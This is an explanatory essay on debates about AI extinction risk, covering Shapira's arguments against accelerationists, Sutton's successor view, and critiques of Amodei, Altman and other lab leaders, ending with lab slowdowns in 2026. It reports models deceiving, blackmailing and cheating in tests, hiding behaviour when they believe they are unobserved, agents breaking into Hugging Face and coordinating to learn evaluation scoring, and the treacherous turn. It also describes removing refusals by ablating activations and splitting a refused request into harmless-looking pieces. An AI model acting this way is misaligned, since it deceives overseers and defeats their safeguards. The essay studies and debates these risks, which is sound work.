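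They began with "foom", the idea that an AI could improve itself so fast that it leaves everyone else behind. The AI designs a better AI, which designs the next one sooner. Suppose the first doubling of ability takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. All the doublings would fit inside 24 months (12 + 6 + 3 and so on). If every doubling takes 12 months, growth is still exponential, but people have time to react. If the difficulty of each step grows faster than the AI's ability, progress slows down despite the feedback loop.

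Hardware is the obvious limit on how fast an AI could improve itself. A program can rewrite its code overnight, but building a chip factory takes far longer, and some experiments can't be sped up. The debate had chapters on algorithms versus hardware, real-world delays, and a 10-megabyte AI virus. A superintelligence that small could hide on almost any computer, whereas today's leading models need racks of specialized chips, which makes them easier to locate. The more wasteful current software is, the less hardware limits progress, and the fact that the human brain runs on 20 watts suggests that current software is very wasteful.

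By 2026 this dispute mattered less to Shapira's conclusion than its place at the start of the debate suggests. He now puts the probability of foom at only 10% and the probability of doom at 50%. Even if every foom ended in extinction, slower routes would account for at least 40 of those 50 percentage points. An accelerationist who convinced him that foom won't happen would therefore still leave his estimate of doom above 40%.

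The off switch came up near the end, and Shapira returned to it in a May 2026 livestream. Instrumental convergence gives an AI a reason to stay on, but its operators can still cut the power if they notice in time and the AI hasn't copied itself elsewhere. Open release weakens this safeguard because nobody can switch off every copy of a model once a million people have downloaded it.

A minute after Verdon joined, the discussion turned to a 5% probability of doom by GPT-5. The chapter list doesn't show whose estimate this was. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and doom did not follow, but a 5% estimate already implied a 95% chance of survival, so the outcome is only weak evidence that zero was a better estimate.

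### Sutton and the successors

CSIS's *Between Acceleration and P(Doom)* suggests asking who would benefit from AI, as Abraham Lincoln did about westward expansion. Human extinction would seem to benefit nobody unless machines count as beneficiaries, and Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, thinks they do. Sutton pioneered reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. In *Richard Sutton Dismisses AI Extinction Fears with Simplistic Arguments*, Shapira (2024) spent 86 minutes responding to an interview Sutton gave Daniel Faggella.

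Sutton later gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-step argument that AI, or humans augmented with it, will succeed us. He argued that no one government or shared view runs the world, that researchers will work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent things will gain resources and power.

Shapira could agree with nearly all of that. But Sutton wants people to be proud of it, as the next great stage of the universe after stars, planets and life. He thinks humanity's record is fairly poor and that having been here first doesn't entitle us to control the future. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports his view that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. In the talk abstract *The future of AI*, Sutton also rejects centralized control based on fear, much as Verdon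 does.

The main disagreement is over what would count as a good future. In *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, from May 2026, Shapira called himself a transhumanist and said he could accept digital descendants, such as uploaded humans. But he objects that people who accept successors in principle end up endorsing whatever wins, even something as worthless as a cancer. He thinks at least 20% of all humans who have ever lived would broadly approve of modern life if they heard a full description, despite disliking parts of it. He wants successors that we could approve of in the same way.

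His opponent, who posts as Lumpenspace, put the chance that no biological humans remain at about 30% and the chance that nothing valuable survives at close to zero. He expects a superintelligence to have goals we can't understand, but not boring ones. Two people could thus make the same forecast about humans but report P(doom)s of 30% and 0%, so comparing their numbers is useless until each has defined doom.

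Sutton told Patel that some outcomes would be bad and that change should be voluntary, not imposed on people. An AI that killed everyone would fail that test, so the risk of extinction matters on his view too. Shapira's episode has a chapter on the "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once it no longer needs to. If that is likely, Sutton's hope for decentralized cooperation depends on AIs that have no lasting reason to cooperate.

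### Is AI an exception?

According to Shapira, Verdon's side thinks doom would be "an illegal exception" to the rule that accelerating new technology is always humanity's best bet. Shapira accepts the rule for almost everything else. The last chapter of the 2023 debate is titled "Why Liron is 'e/acc at Heart'", and in 2026 he still called himself a techno-optimist in the short term. He makes an exception for superintelligence because it could pursue its own goals against people less capable than itself. Engineers made aircraft safe by studying crashes, but nobody would survive a superintelligence catastrophe to study it.

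The bomb is therefore more than an analogy in this dispute. Anyone who thinks nuclear weapons shouldn't spread has already accepted one exception to the rule and can more easily accept a second. Horowitz avoids this problem by denying that nuclear weapons are an exception.

History alone can't settle the dispute, because people can only ever look back on a past in which no technology has killed everyone, however lucky that past was. Near misses such as Goldsboro are more informative than survival itself. A run of harmless AI models can't settle it either, because Shapira also expects models to be mostly harmless until they are capable enough to win.

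Evidence on whether safety fixes keep working as models improve would be more useful. AI is behaving like aviation if developers correct a fault in one model and the correction holds in a much stronger one, but not if stronger models learn to pass the test and keep the fault. Whatever one's view of the bomb, open release can be tested by whether defenders with a freely available model can repair software faster than attackers with the same model can break into it.

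## Replies to the heads of AI labs

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts much more of Shapira's argument than Casado or Andreessen does. He thinks AI could be better than people at essentially everything within a few years, and that such systems might destroy humanity if their training goes wrong. He disagrees with Shapira mainly about alignment, which he thinks careful companies have a good chance of getting right. To answer him, Shapira has to show that being careful won't be enough, since Amodei already agrees that AI is dangerous.

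### Amodei's case

In January 2026 Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in about 2027. He thinks an AI "country of geniuses" like this could probably take over the world if it chose to, so the risk depends on how likely it is to make that choice.

Some people think AI can't act against people's wishes because developers train it to do what people ask. Amodei replied that models have already deceived, blackmailed and cheated in tests. Others think training will inevitably produce a system that seeks power. They argue that a model practices on many tasks, learns that gaining power helps with most of them, and applies that lesson to the real world.

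Amodei thinks this argument is too simple because it assumes that a model pursues one narrow goal by whatever means work best. He says Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike characters, or "personas", from the human writing they first train on. In his account, later training mostly selects among these personas, though it can also teach a model how to go about a task. For example, a model that has learned to work like a conscientious bookkeeper won't necessarily consider taking over the bank to balance the books faster.

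Personas can also go wrong, since a model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, or decide that it is in a video game that it wins by defeating everyone else. Amodei therefore considers misalignment a real risk, but not inevitable "or even probable, from first principles". He proposes training models on a written constitution, studying their inner workings, monitoring them in use and passing laws that make companies disclose what they find. He thinks much stronger action may eventually be justified, but only with "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today".

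### Checking the replies against the essay

In *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, the February 2026 episode with Harlan Stewart, Shapira's first complaint was a "missing mood". Amodei expects superintelligence within a couple of years, and Shapira thought a person who believed that should sound terrified.

This is the weakest of the complaints. Amodei wrote that humanity needs to wake up, that a competent official might call the situation the most serious national security threat in a century, and that there is no time to lose. Shapira later softened the charge to "mostly missing". He also attributed to Amodei a P(doom) below 2%, while admitting that he was putting words in Amodei's mouth. The essay contains no such number, and in September 2025 Amodei had publicly put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. That covers more than extinction, but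 it is hard to reconcile with a figure below 2%. Shapira has a better case if he means that proposals such as disclosure laws are too mild for a possible takeover in two years.

Stewart complained that Amodei defines "doomerism" as the belief that doom is inevitable, which almost nobody in Stewart's camp holds. Stewart puts his P(doom) at 75% and said that if he thought doom was inevitable, he would just relax.

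He was only half right about the definition. Amodei used the word for that belief and, more generally, for thinking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious way", and he acknowledged that many people had thought about it soberly for years. But he attributed the version of the power-seeking argument that claims inevitability to "many who adopt the doomerism I described", and he spent most of his effort on that version. Stewart holds that misalignment is probable but not inevitable, a claim Amodei dismissed in a few words. Amodei named nobody, so people who had thought soberly about the risk couldn't tell whether he meant them.

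The next dispute was about theory. Amodei wrote that the pessimists mistake "a vague conceptual argument" for "definitive proof", and that people who don't build AI every day badly underestimate how often a tidy story turns out wrong. Stewart replied that any prediction about a system nobody has built needs some theory to connect it to what people have already seen. He also thought proof was a strange standard for an argument about risk.

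Stewart is right about the standard, since a 75% estimate doesn't claim proof. But Amodei didn't reject arguments just for being theoretical. He called himself "somewhat skeptical" of an overly theoretical approach, and he made a conceptual argument himself, that intelligence, agency, coherence and poor controllability together are a recipe for existential danger. Shapira partly conceded this during the episode when he suggested that Amodei might simply be unconvinced. On that reading, Amodei is objecting to the level of confidence. Surprises in training are an equally good reason to distrust an estimate of 90% or 1%.

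Stewart also rejected the idea that having several goals makes a system safer, since someone who wants three things can put them in one sentence and call it a goal. Shapira compared this to a chess player who will accept checkmate in any corner of the board but is no less intent on winning. In the LessWrong discussion *on the adolescence of technology*, a commenter added that the pessimists had argued at length for the single-minded AI, so it wasn't a hidden assumption. These replies are effective against the word "narrow". But a chess player can want to win and still refuse to cheat, and the replies don't really address Amodei's claim that training can teach a model how to act as well as what to achieve.

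The last complaint holds up best. Amodei asked for stronger evidence without specifying what it would look like. Shapira wanted a list of findings that would make Amodei a doomer, and Stewart added that people with billions of dollars at stake need to commit in advance, because otherwise they can always decide that the moment hasn't come. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, did set written thresholds of a kind, tying stricter safeguards to particular capabilities. But those thresholds governed one company's precautions, and the essay contains none for the "much more significant action" that Amodei thought might become necessary.

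Amodei's own examples make the omission worse. He reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognize some of Anthropic's alignment tests, and that another model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal state to make it believe it wasn't being tested. A more capable model might therefore hide the evidence he was waiting for. He hopes that examining a model's internals will reveal that evidence, so his case depends heavily on a science he describes as unfinished.

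In his essay, Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", partly because nobody could enforce it on authoritarian countries. Stewart answered that advanced chips are a bottleneck that governments can control. The essay supports Stewart more than he noticed, since Amodei wants to deny those countries chips and remarked in a footnote that export controls "appear to mostly just work". Policing the chips that countries already have would still be a problem for a treaty.

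### The goal engine

Shapira's deeper objection is that Amodei studies the wrong part of the system, which Shapira calls "psychoanalyzing the AI". His alternative starts from a claim about plans.

Suppose a company asks an AI to raise $10 million by the end of the month. Suppose also that selling more of its product has a 5% chance of working, a loan has a 40% chance, and stealing the money from a badly defended bank has a 60% chance. Those chances depend on customers, lenders and the bank's security, and they are the same whether the AI is kind or cruel. An AI that is very good at getting things done has to estimate them well. Shapira uses the term "goal engine" for the part of the AI that makes these estimates and finds the actions most likely to reach a given goal.

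The personality is then more like a driver. It chooses the goal and rejects plans it dislikes, so a decent AI proposes the loan. But the estimate for the theft is still there, and anyone who removes the rule against stealing gets a capable thief without building a new engine. Shapira thinks removing the rule would take a few lines of code, such as a setting that lets every request through.

He supports this with the example of an AI defending a bank, which has to work out what a thief would do and so must find good plans for a goal it doesn't share. He also recalls people telling him that chatbots were harmless because they only answered questions. He replied that a better chatbot would become an agent as soon as someone put it in a loop, asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer. He sees Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as fulfilling that prediction.

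Shapira wants a separate field, which he calls intellidynamics, to study what any sufficiently capable intelligence tends to do. He models it on thermodynamics, which sets limits for every heat engine regardless of design. He includes instrumental convergence in this field because he sees it as a fact about which plans work, and therefore one that holds even for minds nobody has built yet.

Shapira also worries about successors. Software written by a friendly superintelligence wouldn't automatically inherit its author's character. He imagined a user asking a superintelligent Claude for a ten-megabyte program that could grow into something equally smart. If Claude refused, the user could ask for one file at a time, or pretend to need help with a textbook. Preserving the author's personality takes deliberate effort in every generation and doesn't help the program reach its goals.

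Stewart was less worried about this than Shapira. He expected that a sufficiently capable AI could solve alignment for its own successors and would avoid making one that opposed its values, though he doubted that anyone would know what those values were. That is a reasonable answer to accidental successors, but it helps less against a deceptive user, because the AI would have to recognize the project from its pieces.

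Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who published a long reply to Yudkowsky in 2023, would dispute the idea that an AI has an all-purpose planner with a character attached to it. He argues that training data shapes a network's abilities and tendencies together. The network may be a large collection of learned habits that are both skills and inclinations. A model that became capable by helping people would then be good at helping in particular, and somebody would have to retrain much of it to make it good at conquest.

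Pope's argument weakens an important step in Shapira's. The ranking of plans may be an objective fact, but an AI has to learn to find it, and what it learns depends on what it practices. The argument also applies to an AI's successors. If ability comes from data, ten megabytes of code can't contain much of it, so a successor would need its own training, and whoever chose the data would also be choosing the successor's character.

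One of Amodei's examples fits Pope's picture. Anthropic told Claude not to cheat in its training environments but trained it in some where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, seemed to conclude that it was a "bad person", and became destructive in other ways, so a narrow skill had changed its whole character. But Anthropic fixed the problem by changing the instructions to tell Claude that cheating was welcome in those environments. A sentence or two was enough to change Claude's character in either direction, which is close to what Shapira fears.

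A 2024 experiment by Andy Arditi and colleagues is better evidence for Shapira. They studied 13 open chat models and found that a single direction in each model's internal activity governed whether it refused harmful requests. When they erased that direction, the models stopped refusing and lost little of their other ability. The altered models still did what users asked, so they hadn't acquired goals of their own. But Shapira's argument about redirection only requires that character be much easier to remove than ability, and this appears to be true of refusals for anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. The experiment isn't evidence that an AI would lose its character unprompted, so that part of his case still depends on the argument from successors.

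### Altman, Shear and Aaronson

Shapira compared Amodei's remark about people who don't build AI with a clip in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called Yudkowsky "a little bit of a prophet of doom" who wasn't close enough to the details of the technology. Altman also said he liked Yudkowsky and was grateful he existed. Shapira's summary was that Altman thinks Yudkowsky has no idea about language models, which is harsher than what Altman said in the clip. Building AI might well improve someone's predictions, but the way to show that is to compare forecasts, and neither Altman nor Amodei did.

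Shapira's more serious charge is that Altman named a threshold for slowing down and then ignored it. According to Shapira, Altman said it might be time to slow down when models start surprising their makers with new capabilities, then tweeted a year or two later that guessing the next model's capabilities was a fun puzzle.

Shapira quoted both remarks from memory and gave no date or occasion for the first, so the charge remains unproven. The second closely resembles something Altman told the Financial Times in November 2023, when he called predicting the next model "a fun guessing game". He added that OpenAI was trying to get better at it because prediction matters for safety, which makes him sound less careless than he does in Shapira's version. In February 2023, Altman had written that it would probably be important for developers to coordinate to slow down at critical junctures. This committed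 him to the idea, but he didn't define a critical juncture, so nobody could have shown that he had passed one. This evidence better supports the complaint that Altman, like Amodei, set no threshold than the complaint that he broke one.

Emmett Shear, the co-founder of Twitch, ran OpenAI for about three days in November 2023 after its board fired Altman. In June 2025, Shapira reacted to Shear's company Softmax, which works on "organic alignment". Shear doubts that people can control a much smarter being by giving it orders. He wants AIs to learn to belong to a larger whole, as cells belong to a body, so that they care about the other members and don't merely obey them.

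Bodies are an awkward precedent for Shear. Nearly all of a person's cells share the same genes and can't survive for long alone, and the immune system kills many abnormal ones, yet some still become cancers. A superintelligence wouldn't share our genes and might not need us. The goal engine also raises a problem for Shear, because even if one AI cared about the whole, someone could alter a copy so that it didn't.

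Shapira's reaction to Scott Aaronson's account of OpenAI was mainly about the company's leaders, though Aaronson never led a lab. Aaronson's best-known project there was a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that lets someone with the key detect its writing. It could catch a student who hands in a chatbot's essay, but it doesn't help make a superintelligence obey. Aaronson has recalled that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, would ask him for a mathematical definition of what it means for an AI to love humanity.

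It is alarming if a company building superintelligence hoped that a visiting complexity theorist would supply that. But one visitor's experience is weak evidence for a title as harsh as Shapira's. OpenAI's later *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) better supports a milder version. It proposes "safety cases", structured arguments from evidence that a training run is acceptably safe, but describes them as "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

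### The labs slow down

The labs' positions changed considerably in the second half of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. In August, METR reported that supposedly isolated agents had coordinated, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. These incidents are close to what Shapira and Stewart had described in February, when Stewart talked about agents breaking into their test environments to get a task done.

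On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the break-in and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach its critical level for hacking ability. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. Two weeks later, Altman told Axios (2026) that "we are just sailing in unknown waters" and that companies like his would have to slow releases so their controls could catch up. Shapira had published his episode about Altman, with "gaslighting" in the title, in August, before that interview.

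OpenAI paused a second time from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, by November the company had moved its frontier training off the live internet and built a system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The system is a real off switch, though a slow one by software standards.

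Amodei moved further from his January position. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models, partly because progress had been drastically faster since about the summer. He had changed his mind on new evidence, as he had said he might. But he hadn't told anyone beforehand what evidence would change it, so Stewart's complaint also still holds.

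In November, Amodei proposed legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators inside the labs, a general slowing of the frontier, and a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without people. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic had meanwhile delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. A passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) gives the main reasons as better alignment and better security for the model's weights. If Shapira is right about the goal engine, security matters as much as alignment, because a thief with the weights could keep the model's ability and discard Claude's character. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Anthropic will also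 wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, Lifland thinks the slowdown would probably have to be international. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible while negotiating an international slowdown.

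Amodei's answer depends on his claim that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, but agreed that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. Shapira could agree with that too, because his engine argument is about systems that can outplan the people checking them.

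Altman has come closer to conceding that such systems would be unsafe for now. On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and co-founder Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Landymore quotes Altman's accompanying statement that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve. Altman gave no figure for the initial limit. Amodei wrote in his November essay that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely, but he similarly didn't say what would persuade it.
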